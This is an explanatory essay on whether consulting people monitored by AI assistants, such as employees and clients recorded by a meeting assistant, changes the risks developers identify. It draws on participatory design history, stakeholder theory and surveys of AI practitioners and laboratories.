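# Consulting people who are monitored by AI assistants but do not control them: does it change which risks developers find?

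## The question and its terms

AI assistants often observe people who did not choose them. A company might buy software that takes the minutes of its meetings, or a family might put a smart camera in a room where a nanny works. The software then records, summarises or rates people who have no say over its settings. A careful developer lists what could go wrong with such a product before releasing it. Whether consulting the people being monitored changes that list is an open question. The answer matters in practice because interviews cost money and can put workers in an awkward position with their employers. In consultation, the developer asks people for their views but still makes the decisions. This gives people less influence than participatory design, an older tradition in which the people a system affects help design it.

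### A running example

In a fictional example, a company buys an AI assistant for its video meetings. The assistant joins each call, records it, and sends out a summary with a list of who agreed to do what. Once a quarter, it also drafts notes on each employee's performance, which the employee's manager edits and signs.

The employer chose the product and pays for it. The manager decides which meetings it joins, how long it keeps the recordings and what the performance notes cover. Both are primary users, meaning people who choose, set up or direct a system and stand to benefit from it.

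The assistant records employees, who may also use it, for example to ask what happened in a meeting they missed. But they cannot switch the recording off, and they see the performance notes only after the manager has signed them. A client who joins a call also appears in the transcript but never uses the assistant.

The employees and the client are non-primary stakeholders, meaning people who are affected by a system but do not choose, direct or control it. They are also monitored people, because the assistant observes them. The two groups are not identical. An employee's partner is a non-primary stakeholder, because a bad appraisal can cost the household a bonus, but the assistant never observes the partner.

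In engineering, an assistant's principals are the parties whose instructions it is built to follow, usually the developer, the business that deploys it and the user. The employee is a principal, within limits, while she is asking for a summary, but the client never is. So the assistant could follow every instruction correctly and still harm the client.

### Hazard, harm and risk

People who assess product safety use the words "harm", "hazard" and "risk" in narrow senses. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

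Under that definition, an assessor could interview fifty employees about the meeting assistant and correctly record almost no harms, because it rarely injures anyone. Later definitions are wider. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from OPSS, the British product safety regulator, includes mental, social and economic effects. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, includes psychological harm, damage to a person's reputation and breaches of labour rights. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The wider sense suits a meeting assistant, which mostly threatens people's reputations, pay and privacy.

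A hazard here is a condition or behaviour of a system, in its setting, that can lead to harm. The definition includes the setting because, as Perset and Aranda point out, hazards lie in an AI system's design, training and operating context as well as in the model. For example, if the assistant sometimes credits a task to the wrong person, that is a nuisance in a reading group but a hazard in a company where the same software drafts performance notes.

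The rest follows from that instance. The harm is that an employee gets a poor appraisal for failing to do something she never agreed to do, and loses her bonus. The risk is how likely that is, taken together with how much the loss hurts her. ISO/IEC breaks the probability into three parts, and some made-up numbers show how they work:

- Exposure to the hazard: the assistant records 60 of her meetings in a quarter.
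- The hazardous event: in one meeting out of 50 it credits her with somebody else's task, which makes 1.2 errors a quarter.
- The chance of avoiding or limiting the harm: she or a colleague reads the summary and corrects nine errors in ten, so 0.12 errors a quarter get through to her appraisal, or about one every two years.

Hazard identification comes before any of this arithmetic. The developer's team writes "credits a task to the wrong person" on a list and notes who could be harmed and how. In the procedure that ISO/IEC recommends, the assessor starts with the likely users "and others affected by the product", goes on to the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, and then identifies each hazard. The assessor then estimates and evaluates the risk and, if it is not tolerable, reduces it. An ordinary safety assessment therefore already includes the client as someone to consider, but considering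 the client is different from consulting them.

A hazard that nobody recognises is left off the list, so nobody estimates its risk or tries to reduce it. ISO/IEC says "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and warns that the public takes it to mean protected from all hazards.

### Targets and bystanders

A monitored person can be a target, whom somebody uses the system to observe, or a bystander, who is caught up in observation done for another purpose. The employee is a target of the performance notes, while the client is a bystander, recorded only because they were on the call. Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues (2025), in *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids*, treat "target" as a role that any user or bystander may also hold, and note that the terminology is not yet settled.

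The assistant's purpose can change while the microphones and recordings stay the same. If the company had bought the assistant only to take minutes, the employees would have become targets when the manager switched on the performance notes. The client would become a target if the sales team asked the assistant to judge from the client's tone how much the client might pay.

People's answers about monitoring can depend on the purpose they have in mind. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in automotive engineering, asked staff whether they would agree to have their meetings recorded. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the 41 replies averaged 1.59, with a median of 1. But the question included a promise that the recording would be deleted after processing and used for no other purpose. Using the recordings for performance notes would break that promise, and the replies don't show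 how staff would have answered without it.

The same person can also be a user in one setting and a monitored person in another. A manager who reads notes on her team may also sit in her own director's recorded meetings. Abu-Salma and colleagues found this in private homes, where some nannies could open the camera feed and some parents who had installed cameras had cameras at their own workplaces. The labels depend on the setting, so anyone recruiting "employees" for a consultation has to ask which position each of them is speaking from, because a manager who does not mind recordings may be thinking of the ones she controls.

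### Two meanings of "primary"

The phrase "primary stakeholder" can mislead readers comparing papers, because some writers classify stakeholders by their use of a system and others by its effect on them.

Textbooks on software design tend to sort stakeholders by whether they use the system. The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* illustrates one such method, CUSTOM, with a restaurant's computer system. The waiters are primary stakeholders because they use the system. The diners are secondary because they receive its output (the bill) without using it. The owner of the restaurant chain, who is affected by the system's success or failure, is tertiary, and the people who design and maintain it are "facilitating". *Human-Computer Interaction*, by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, applies the same scheme to a guide to university courses. Prospective students and careers officers are primary,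 admissions staff are secondary, and the students' families are tertiary.

Community organisers tend to classify stakeholders by how an effort affects them. Community Tool Box's *Identifying and Analyzing Stakeholders and Their Interests* defines primary stakeholders as those an effort stands to affect directly, for better or worse, so a rent-control policy's primary stakeholders include both tenants and landlords. A single paper can use both senses of the term. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) gives end-users as its example of primary stakeholders in the abstract, then defines the term in the introduction as those "clearly and directly affected". The examples in the introduction include parents in child welfare cases, to whom the algorithm is applied.

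Applied to the meeting assistant, the two schemes agree about the manager and the employee but not about the employer or the client:

| Person | Sorted by use | Sorted by effect | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who sets it up | primary | primary | primary user |
| Employer who bought it | tertiary | key (a decision-maker) | primary user |
| Employee who asks it questions | primary | primary | monitored person |
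| Client on a call | secondary | primary | monitored person |

From here on, "primary" stakeholders are those who use and control the assistant, and control is the deciding criterion. An employee who works with the assistant because her company told her to is therefore non-primary. CUSTOM uses the term differently and counts a waiter who had no say in the restaurant's system as primary. When a developer reports having consulted "primary stakeholders", the phrase could mean managers or the people they monitor, and only the recruitment details will show which.

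Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sort people by whether they directly and intentionally interact with a system. They examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the AI. This is fair evidence that harm often reaches people who don't use the system, but weak evidence about meeting assistants. Malicious use, much of it deepfakes, was the most common cause. The databases record single events, so a harm that builds up over a year of appraisals would rarely appear in them, and Li and colleagues add that people may conceal unsanctioned use of AI at work. They also cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, that found the opposite pattern. Their distinction also isn't based on control, since an employee who asks the assistant a question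 counts as interacting, just as her manager does.

### How consultation could change a list of risks

Suppose the developer of the meeting assistant starts with a list of three risks. The assistant could credit tasks to the wrong person, leading to unfair appraisals. An outsider could break in and leak recordings. A summary could leave out a decision, causing a team to waste a week. After the developer talks to employees and clients, the list could change in four ways.

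The list could gain a hazard that none of its three entries covers. Employees might point out that the assistant keeps recording after the client hangs up, when two colleagues stay on the line and one mentions a medical appointment. In *AutoMeet*, the most common staff objection concerned confidential data, with 12 replies, which a developer would probably expect. Four replies said that recording inhibits open discussion and blocks creative ideas, which a list built around data security could easily omit.

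The list of risks could gain a new route to a harm already on it. The developer lists unfair appraisals as a result of the software's mistakes in assigning tasks. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of generative AI at work, describes workers who take less part in meetings, or stay away, because they expect the AI to capture what happens. This makes such mistakes harder to catch, since fewer people are there who can challenge the AI's account. The same harm may then need a different remedy, because better speech recognition would reduce the errors without bringing back anyone who could correct those that remain.

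Or the list could gain a new source of threat. A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who threatens it, which weaknesses they could exploit and what harm could result. In the developer's model, the threat is an outsider. Employees might instead name their manager, who has no need to break in. The domestic workers in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a British study of AI-driven smart home devices, described their employers as people who could use stored logs and automated interpretations to judge and punish them. Designers can sometimes identify such threats without workers' help, though. In *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a study of an AI tool that prompts workers to reflect on their meetings, the researchers themselves warn that employers could use these reflections in performance evaluations.

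Finally, consultation could change how the entries are ranked without changing the entries themselves. The arithmetic above assumed that someone corrects nine errors in ten. If employees tell the developer that hardly anyone opens the summaries, and that one in four is a better guess, then 0.9 errors a quarter get through instead of 0.12. The risk is seven and a half times as large, and the entry may move from the bottom of the list to the top. Strictly, this is part of estimating risk, not identifying hazards. The list also stays the same length, so anyone who only counts entries before and after a consultation will miss the change.

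All four are changes to a document, and the assistant may stay the same. The developer can write down "keeps recording after the client hangs up", judge the risk tolerable and release the same software. A developer might also drop the performance notes because a large customer's lawyers objected, and leave the list unchanged. ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC both treat reducing or controlling risks as a separate stage from identifying them. The two should also be kept separate when judging a consultation, because the people consulted may have little power over the design. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) examined 80 research papers that called their approach participatory and found that most of the projects asked people for input on particular details of implementation without giving them power over the key design decisions.

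## What participatory design says about people who bear a system's costs

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the early 1970s, when trade unions and university researchers started studying the computer systems that employers were buying. The workers in those projects were in roughly the same position as the employee with the meeting assistant, because somebody else had chosen a system that would plan, time or describe their work. Later writers also included people who, like the client on the call, don't work for the buyer.

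Some advocates of participatory design argued that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, while others argued that affected people know things designers do not. Only the second argument gives a reason to expect consultation to change which risks developers find, but the literature has mixed the two from the beginning.

### The union projects

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to run its own research on computerised planning. Nygaard and Bergo (1975) describe it in *The Trade Unions* as the first major Norwegian research project that a union conducted without employers taking part. Under the original, conventional plan, researchers would study a few planning systems, survey the union's goals and write up its demands. But Pelle Ehn writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the union's people could not apply the findings in their daily work, and that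 the unions also had no settled goals for computers.

The project therefore had local unions at four workplaces pick the problems and groups of their members investigate them, with help from the researchers. The groups met for two or three hours at least twice a week. They began with practical problems that every worker knew and picked up technical knowledge as they needed it. The project's best-known result was a series of "data agreements" with employers. The national agreement of 1975 required management to tell shop stewards about planned computer systems, in language a non-specialist could follow, before putting its decisions into effect. It also required management to give them access to the documentation.

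The Swedish project DEMOS (1975–1979), on which Ehn worked, included a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, where the state railway wanted to install a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management's project groups, each with at least one union representative, interviewed workers about how they did their jobs. The groups then split the jobs into small steps and matched the steps with a database of timings from several big companies, so that the computer could issue orders such as "crawl into position" and "remove cotter pin".

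After two years of this, the union set up its own group of 14 people, which asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings. As they talked, the group and the researchers came to think that the threat to the workers' skill mattered more than inaccurate timings, and they shifted the inquiry to who should plan the work. The union demanded a halt to ISA-KLAR until it had an agreement on the system's design and use. Management officially accepted this and let small groups, half of them repair workers, test a way of planning in which teams organised their own work.

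The list of risks changed in this case, and the change was important because better timings would have done nothing to protect the workers' skills. But the case is not a clean test, because the new concern came out of talks between workers and researchers, and nobody can say which group raised it. Ehn also took part in the project and says openly that the researchers sided with the workers.

These projects included people because they were labour in a conflict with capital, and the union spoke for them. This left out anyone the union did not represent. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) gives the example of UTOPIA (1981–1984), in which the Nordic graphic workers' union and researchers designed new software for laying out newspaper pages. Newspapers also employed typists, who were women, to key in what journalists had written on typewriters. Their jobs would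 disappear once journalists had computers. One study proposed that the typists take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of this in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved. They conclude that the project supported the graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men.

The Florence project (1984–1987) built software for nurses and also brought physicians and nursing assistants into the project group, but patients belonged to none of these professions. Its researchers learned that users differ even within a single hospital ward.

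### Grudin's meeting scheduler

Jonathan Grudin's *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988) starts from a commercial question, why expensive software for groups kept failing, and this leads him to the people who bear the costs. ("CSCW" stands for computer-supported cooperative work.) His first example is a feature that schedules meetings automatically. The person calling the meeting enters a list of names, and the program searches their electronic calendars for a time when everyone is free.

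Automatic meeting scheduling works only if everyone keeps an electronic calendar. Grudin took his evidence from field reports by Susan Ehrlich, who found that managers kept electronic calendars, usually through a secretary, and that people without secretaries were much less likely to keep them. When a manager scheduled a meeting with subordinates, the program would treat every hour in their empty calendars as free and book a time that clashed with their other commitments. To make the feature work, the subordinates would have to maintain calendars they had no other use for, and the manager would get the benefit.

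Grudin thinks developers missed this because the managers who approve such products imagine using them. They "see the potential benefits for people similar to themselves" and overlook the extra work for everybody else. He finds the same split between benefit and extra work in recorded voice messages, where the speaker avoids typing but the listener cannot skim. He also asks whether an application is worth having if it takes an hour a week from each member of a group and saves one person an hour, and whether the answer changes if that person is the manager.

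One of Grudin's examples concerns monitoring directly. When an employee reported a priority problem to a project management system, the system began requesting progress reports to forward to the chief executive. Employees soon stopped reporting such problems. The system detected that they had stopped using it and alerted an administrator, so they wrote programs that periodically opened their files and changed the dates. The company eventually withdrew the software. The story is an anecdote that Grudin heard from a colleague, but it illustrates that people who feel watched may feed a system false data, a hazard the system's buyers had evidently not planned for.

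Grudin includes subordinates because group software fails if they don't do the work it requires. He discusses the ethics of forcing people to do that work only in a short appendix, which he calls "cursory". His reason for including subordinates is weaker for a meeting assistant. A subordinate could make the scheduler fail by doing nothing, but an employee who does nothing in a recorded meeting still appears in the transcript. Grudin did foresee that people might resist systems that record what they would rather keep inside the meeting. But resisting takes some power, and a client who badly wants the contract may not have much. In a later article, *Groupware and Social Dynamics*, Grudin expanded his diagnosis to eight problem areas and still held that many of the expensive failures were not technical.

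### From users to everyone affected

At about the same time, Ken Eason, a British ergonomist, classified users by how closely they work with a system. Primary users work with it often and directly. Secondary users work with it occasionally or through somebody else. Tertiary users are people who are affected by the system or who influence its purchase. The scheme includes people who may never use the system, but it puts the client on the call in the same category as the employer who bought the assistant, which ignores the difference in power between them.

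Batya Friedman, who developed value sensitive design in the 1990s as a way of building ethical concerns into technology, drew a simpler distinction. Direct stakeholders interact with a system, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without interacting with it. Friedman's group later applied the idea to people filmed crossing a university plaza. Being affected is enough to count as an indirect stakeholder, so the client and the employee's partner both qualify. Ajmani and colleagues report a criticism that marginalised people can be neglected in such a broad category, because it does not separate those who stand to lose a job from those who are mildly inconvenienced.

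Baumer (2015), in *Usees*, gave the name "usees" to people who are neither clearly users of a system nor clearly non-users. Someone whose voice is in a transcript fits this description well, because the assistant has processed her speech without her using it. The term describes monitored people better than "indirect stakeholder" does, though it gives little indication of who put them in that position. Levy (2015), in *The User as Network*, objected that most models of use still treat each person as fairly isolated, and proposed seeing a user as a set of power relations and ties to institutions. On that view, the fact that an employee's manager signs the notes the assistant drafts matters more than whether the employee uses the software herself.

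Werner Ulrich, a Swiss systems theorist, had already made power a central concern in 1983 with critical systems heuristics, a set of twelve questions for examining any plan. *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* explains that each question has two forms, one about what is the case and one about what ought to be. For the meeting assistant, the answer to "Who is the beneficiary?" might be "the manager", while the answer to "Who ought to be?" might be "everyone in the meeting". A difference between the two answers shows what people need to debate.

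Nine of Ulrich's questions concern the people involved in a plan, meaning those who benefit from it, control it or supply expertise. The other three concern people who are affected by the plan but not involved in it. Ulrich asks who acts as "witness" for them, including those who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations. He adds that deciding whom to consult is itself a judgment that others should be able to challenge. A developer's list of interviewees therefore needs the same scrutiny as its list of risks.

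Ulrich argues for including affected people on grounds of legitimacy, because no method or expertise can by itself justify imposing a plan's effects on them. But his scheme has no way to make the powerful answer. The Systems Thinking Alliance's glossary entry *Critical Systems Heuristics* notes that the scheme often works only where there is a public sphere strong enough to overcome existing power and coercion, and few companies have one. If an employee asks in a meeting who benefits from the recording, for example, her manager can move on without answering.

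The schemes place the people around the meeting assistant differently:

| Scheme | Employee in the meeting | Client on the call | Employer who bought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union projects | included, through the union | left out | opposing party |
| Grudin | included if the system needs extra work from her | not considered | decision-maker |
| Eason | primary or secondary user | tertiary user | tertiary user |
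| Friedman | direct stakeholder when she asks it questions | indirect stakeholder | indirect, unless also a user |
| Baumer | both user and usee | usee | not a usee |
| Ulrich | affected | affected | involved |

Only the union projects and Ulrich sort people by their power over the system, and of those two, only Ulrich includes the client.

### Secondary stakeholders in AI

Ajmani and colleagues studied this question in AI in 2025 by interviewing twelve people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers, who label, write or moderate material that companies use to train models. They recruited through researchers' Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums. Their working definition of a secondary stakeholder is someone who influences AI systems broadly but has no direct contract with one. A monitored person does not necessarily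 fit this definition. The client on the call would qualify only if the recording ended up as training data.

Ajmani and colleagues measure participation against three ideals, arranged as a ladder modeled on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. Informedness means having enough information and understanding to decide whether to take part. Consent means being able to agree or refuse without coercion. Agency means being able to shape the outcome of taking part. Nobody can reach a higher rung without the ones below it.

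Most of the data workers lacked all three. One, a paid content moderator called Fiona in the study, did not realise that her work was training an AI. The company showed her samples when it hired her and warned that the job might be "slightly challenging". It then gave her gruesome videos of the war in her home country, and she had no way to withdraw her consent. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that her platform supplied data to language models, but she could only accept this or leave a community she cared about. An annotator of therapy sessions had a better arrangement because her company let her refuse a session she found too hard.

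The activists were pressing for changes such as shorter consent documents, because workers paid by the task skip long ones. The researchers and developers could inform and consult people they met in person, but not the much larger number of people whose data they used. One researcher wrote public articles to explain language models, but the effort felt hollow to her because she could not know whether the articles reached those people.

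An employee who can avoid the meeting assistant only by resigning is in much the same position as Sabrina. The ladder also separates consent to an interview about the assistant from consent to being recorded, which a consultation can easily confuse. She may freely agree to the interview without ever having agreed to the recording. The interview may leave her better informed, but it gives her little agency if the developer still makes the decision.

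The study's twelve participants, several of them recruited because they were already active on these issues, can show what such frustrations are like but not how common they are. Ajmani and colleagues mostly report on whether people have a say, and they did not compare the hazards that secondary stakeholders see with those that users or developers see.

### A right to a say

Bjerknes and Bratteteig list three reasons writers usually give for letting users take part in design: it improves the knowledge behind the system, it gives people realistic expectations and lowers their resistance, and it makes the workplace more democratic. Lower resistance mainly helps whoever wants the system accepted, and it can hide risks that resistance would reveal.

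The democratic reason is a claim about rights. Ehn says everyone should be able to take an equal part in decisions about their own life, at work as well as at elections. Scandinavian law adopted a weaker version. Norway's Working Environment Act requires employers to keep workers informed about the systems used to plan their work. *Participatory Design* (2022), a set of teaching slides from the University of Oslo, traces the Act's rules on participation to the union projects. A Swedish law of 1977 required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes, but let the employer decide if the talks failed.

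This right to a say does not depend on what people report. Employees and clients would have just as strong a claim if they named exactly the hazards the developer had already listed. A developer also cannot satisfy the claim by collecting many useful reports of hazards and then deciding alone.

The argument from knowledge and the argument from rights also call for consulting different people. A developer who only wants knowledge can stop after ten employees if the last three added nothing new, or can talk to someone who left the company last year. If employees have a right to be consulted, neither is enough, because every current employee has the same claim.

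Consulting everyone affected is difficult at scale. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when an AI system faces the whole public. The usual answer is to consult representatives, such as a union or something like Ulrich's witness. This is reasonable, but a representative may protect some of the affected people from the others, as the case of the newspaper typists shows.

*Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) lists experts under "sources of knowledge" and witnesses under "sources of legitimacy". The same employee could fill either role. It would help people planning a consultation to record which role each person is invited to fill, because an expert needs only her own experience, while a witness has to know what her colleagues think.

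### What affected people are supposed to know

None of these texts sets out the argument from knowledge in full, but it has four premises, and a consultation will change the list of risks only if all of them hold:

1. Being exposed to a system teaches people about its effects.
2. Designers do not already know what those people have learned.
3. Asking brings the knowledge out.
4. Designers can use what they hear.

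People can learn surprisingly little about a system from being exposed to it. Fiona did her job without knowing what it was for, and Sabrina said her fellow moderators mostly did not think about where their work went. At Örebro, the union had dealt with ISA-KLAR for two years before it asked for a check on the timings. An employee who sees her performance notes only after the manager has signed them cannot know what the assistant drafted.

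Ehn replies that people need time and help to study the system, and he calls building up this knowledge independently the most important prerequisite for union participation in design. This seems to have worked at Örebro, where the basic investigation took 15 months and the follow-up another year. But Ehn is conceding a good deal, because the knowledge then comes from both exposure to the system and study, while an hour's interview draws only on exposure.

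Ulrich's simpler reply is that experts and lay people are equals on the question of what a plan should take into account, so a lay person can expose a gap by asking about it. His example is a villager who asks which local people will have the means and skills to adopt a new farming method. Similarly, a client could ask what the assistant records after they hang up. That question could add a hazard to the list even though the client doesn't know the answer.

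It is harder to show that designers lack the knowledge. Grudin's own analysis somewhat weakens his argument, because he worked out what was wrong with the meeting scheduler from published field reports, by asking who does the work and who gets the benefit. A developer could ask a colleague the same question. Grudin answers that most people in the industry learned their trade on single-user software, where their own reaction is a decent guide to everyone else's. When a manager looks at group software and thinks "I would like these features", her reaction is a guide only to what other managers would like.

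Ulrich would add that choosing which facts are relevant reflects a prior judgment about whose concerns count, often without the person noticing. Both replies explain why designers tend to miss things, but they do not show that designers must, and a developer who has read Grudin may miss less. Grudin's evidence for the tendency is also inconclusive, because the failed products he describes had other problems, such as technical faults and storage costs in voice systems.

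How much of their knowledge people can share depends heavily on how they are asked. The UTOPIA researchers began with interviews and used them to write descriptions of the planned system, but these were too abstract for the graphic workers to respond to. Consultation worked better when the researchers built mock-ups, with paper boxes for the mouse and laser printer and large drawings for the screen, and the workers laid out pages with them. To explain the difference, Ehn draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and says that a skilled person can tell whether a job is going right without being able to state the rules she follows.

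The method suits people who have a craft to demonstrate. A client has no such skill with the meeting assistant, but a developer could stage a short meeting and ask the client to react to the assistant's summary.

People may also withhold what they know, as the employees in Grudin's story did once their reports started going to the chief executive. The unions responded by investigating separately from management. According to *The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992), the reasoning was that worker representatives who sit only on management's project groups are likely to end up as "hostages" with no real influence.

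Kraft and Bansler are also the main critics of the idea that designers can use what they hear. They conclude in their review that the union projects had no major effect on everyday practice in Scandinavian workplaces. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* bought the technology UTOPIA had designed, but its management refused the new organisation of work meant to accompany it, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. Elsewhere, management had often made the important decisions before involving employees.

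Most of this evidence concerns changing workplaces, which is harder than adding to a list of risks, so the premise is safer for identifying hazards than for redesign. Bjerknes and Bratteteig accept much of the criticism about redesign. They write that participation becomes a "pleasant experiment" for those who took part if the organisation won't adopt the changes they propose. But they point out that the early projects contributed to laws and agreements still in force in 1995.

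The Örebro case gives some support to both sides. A 1988 review found that the union's work there had lasted, and credited the union's perspective, the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management. It also noted that the shop had a new managing director whose ideas about efficient organisation largely matched the union's. The workers' knowledge may have had more influence because the director already agreed with them.

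Designers can also use knowledge against the people who supplied it. ISA-KLAR's project groups interviewed the repair workers and used their answers to specify and time their movements. An employee who tells the developer how she and her colleagues get round the meeting assistant may be helping the developer to stop them. To guard against this danger, the Örebro union wanted to negotiate a project's directives before work began, to approve the design methods, and to have the cost of its own investigation counted as part of the investment. It also demanded that the changes lead to no work measurement of individuals or groups.

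## Whom AI developers consult now

The repair workers at Örebro had a union that could demand a halt to the new system. Most people whom AI affects have no such organisation, so whether anybody asks for their views depends mainly on the developer. Ordinary commercial teams mostly consult only their users and customers, and many don't consult users either. At least one of the largest laboratories has surveyed people who never use AI, but none of these laboratories' published consultations seems to have asked people about a product that was observing them.

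### What the guidance recommends

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares the advice developers receive with what they do. The researchers first collected 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, Amnesty International and the White House science office. They left out guidance written by companies because they wanted to compare outsiders' hopes with commercial practice.

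In the documents, the 29 organisations gave five main reasons for involving stakeholders. Twenty-six hoped it would give affected communities more power over decisions, and 26 hoped it would teach developers more about the setting in which people use a system. Twenty-two said it would help developers anticipate risks, 16 mentioned public understanding and trust, and 15 mentioned outside scrutiny.

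Among the organisations that mentioned risk, some expected consultation to make formal impact assessments more accurate, and others thought a wider range of people would predict a wider range of harms. Some wanted marginalised communities involved because they might notice discrimination that developers had missed. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, for example, recommends consulting "diverse communities, stakeholders, and domain experts" to identify a system's risks.

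So about three quarters of these organisations believe that consultation changes which risks developers find. This figure counts recommendations and does not measure whether the recommended consultations work. The guidance also uses both the argument from rights and the argument from knowledge, much as participatory design does.

### What practitioners report

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Most questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, so that people would describe what had happened rather than what they approved of. Overall, 58% had involved typical end users. While 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but 4% had involved members of the public.

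The published percentages also make it possible to work out how many practitioners involved a group they expected to affect:

| Group | Involved by practitioners who expected an effect on it | Involved by practitioners who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 60 of 97 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 6 of 42 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| General public | 3 of 37 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

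None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant, and Kallina and colleagues conclude that involvement did not depend on expected impact. The survey doesn't support that conclusion, because the lower rows contain so few people that it could easily have missed a real difference. Based on these counts, expecting an effect on non-users could plausibly have lowered their involvement by as much as 7 percentage points or raised it by as much as 17.

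The low overall level of involvement is a firmer finding. Of the 42 practitioners who believed their system affected non-users, 36 had not involved them. The exact figure is still uncertain, because eight people reported involving "affected non-users" after saying that their system affected none. They may have consulted non-users first and then decided there was no effect, or they may have read the options loosely.

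The survey also found that more than a third of the practitioners who expected to affect end users had not involved typical end users. Kallina and colleagues sorted 120 of the practitioners by whether they built for a regulated industry, and 32 of those 120 had involved nobody from outside.

Regulation may make developers more likely to involve affected non-users. In regulated industries, 10 of 58 practitioners had done so, compared with 3 of 62 elsewhere. The difference is no longer significant after Kallina and colleagues correct for the 15 comparisons they made, so it is only weak evidence. But it fits the reasons practitioners gave for involving people. The most common was to understand people's needs (58%). Only 28% cited legal requirements, but those who did ranked them second in importance. Just 11% said they wanted to give some agency to the people affected.

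The sample has several limits. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so they filtered for skills such as coding and interface design and then asked about AI experience. A quarter of the respondents had worked on AI for less than a year, and 84% lived in Europe. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who cared about the subject, and involvement may be even rarer among other developers. The respondents are not a sample of the frontier laboratories, which build the most capable general-purpose models, so the survey can't be used to determine what those laboratories do.

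Its categories also don't separate monitored people from those who monitor them. About two thirds of the systems were for internal use, either at the practitioner's own organisation or at a customer's. An employee whose company requires her to use a meeting assistant would count as an end user, and so would the manager who reads its notes about her. The 58% could therefore include many monitored people or hardly any.

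Most practitioners did not think their system affected non-users. This must be true of some systems, such as a tool that forecasts demand for spare parts. But a developer of a meeting assistant who forgets that clients join meetings would give the same answer, and would never consider whether to consult them.

Two earlier studies, both from 2023, had similar findings. Groves and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed 12 people about public participation at commercial AI laboratories. According to Kallina and colleagues' summary, these practitioners knew the recommended methods but rarely described using them at work, and often blamed a lack of time and money. They were chosen for their positive attitude towards participation, so their colleagues had probably done less. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* found that most of the 80 research papers it reviewed gave participants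 little power. It also drew on interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners.

Groves and colleagues also concluded that participation works only if developers clearly understand the context in which people will use a system. A company that builds a meeting assistant can meet this condition fairly easily, but this is harder for the laboratory that supplies the underlying model, because people may also use that model to tutor children and write code.

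### What the leading laboratories have done

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both since asked large numbers of people about AI. In its most recent effort, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic invites anyone to send in a question about AI and promises to report publicly on what it does in response. It had already held dozens of in-person focus groups. It also travelled across the United States to collect questions, including one from a substitute teacher who had waited six years for the diagnosis of a chronic illness and wanted to know whether AI would make diagnosis quicker.

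The open invitation gives monitored people some say in which topics are raised. A client could write in to ask what a meeting assistant keeps after they leave the call, but they would first have to suspect that it keeps something. Anthropic's example questions are also much broader than this, such as whether AI can give someone's children a better future.

The Public Record, a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June, is the clearest evidence against the complaint. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025. Anthropic says this was the first time it had spoken to the general public, which let it reach people who don't use AI.

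Of people who never used AI, 70% said they worried that it would take jobs, compared with 54% of people who used it at work every day. The share who worried about becoming mentally dependent on AI was also 16 percentage points higher among people who never used it at work than among those who used it there daily. Using AI may make people less worried, or less worried people may be more likely to use it. In either case, a company that listened only to its users would underestimate how worried everyone else was. These fears are general, though. Before adding job losses to a meeting assistant's list of hazards, a developer would need to know how the assistant might contribute to them.

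Surveillance was one of the 20 possible harms in the survey, and Anthropic counts it among the most common worries. Anthropic also asked people how much they wanted AI involved in 14 kinds of task in their own jobs, but this question concerns them as people who might do the task with AI's help. The published results include no question about whether an AI product had recorded or assessed the respondent, although a sample this large must contain many people whose meetings at work are recorded.

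Anthropic has also held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes. People who attended meetings in late March told Scientific American that the goal was to help refine Anthropic's constitution, which sets out Claude's values. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both met religious groups at a round table, and that advocates of AI regulation were sceptical.

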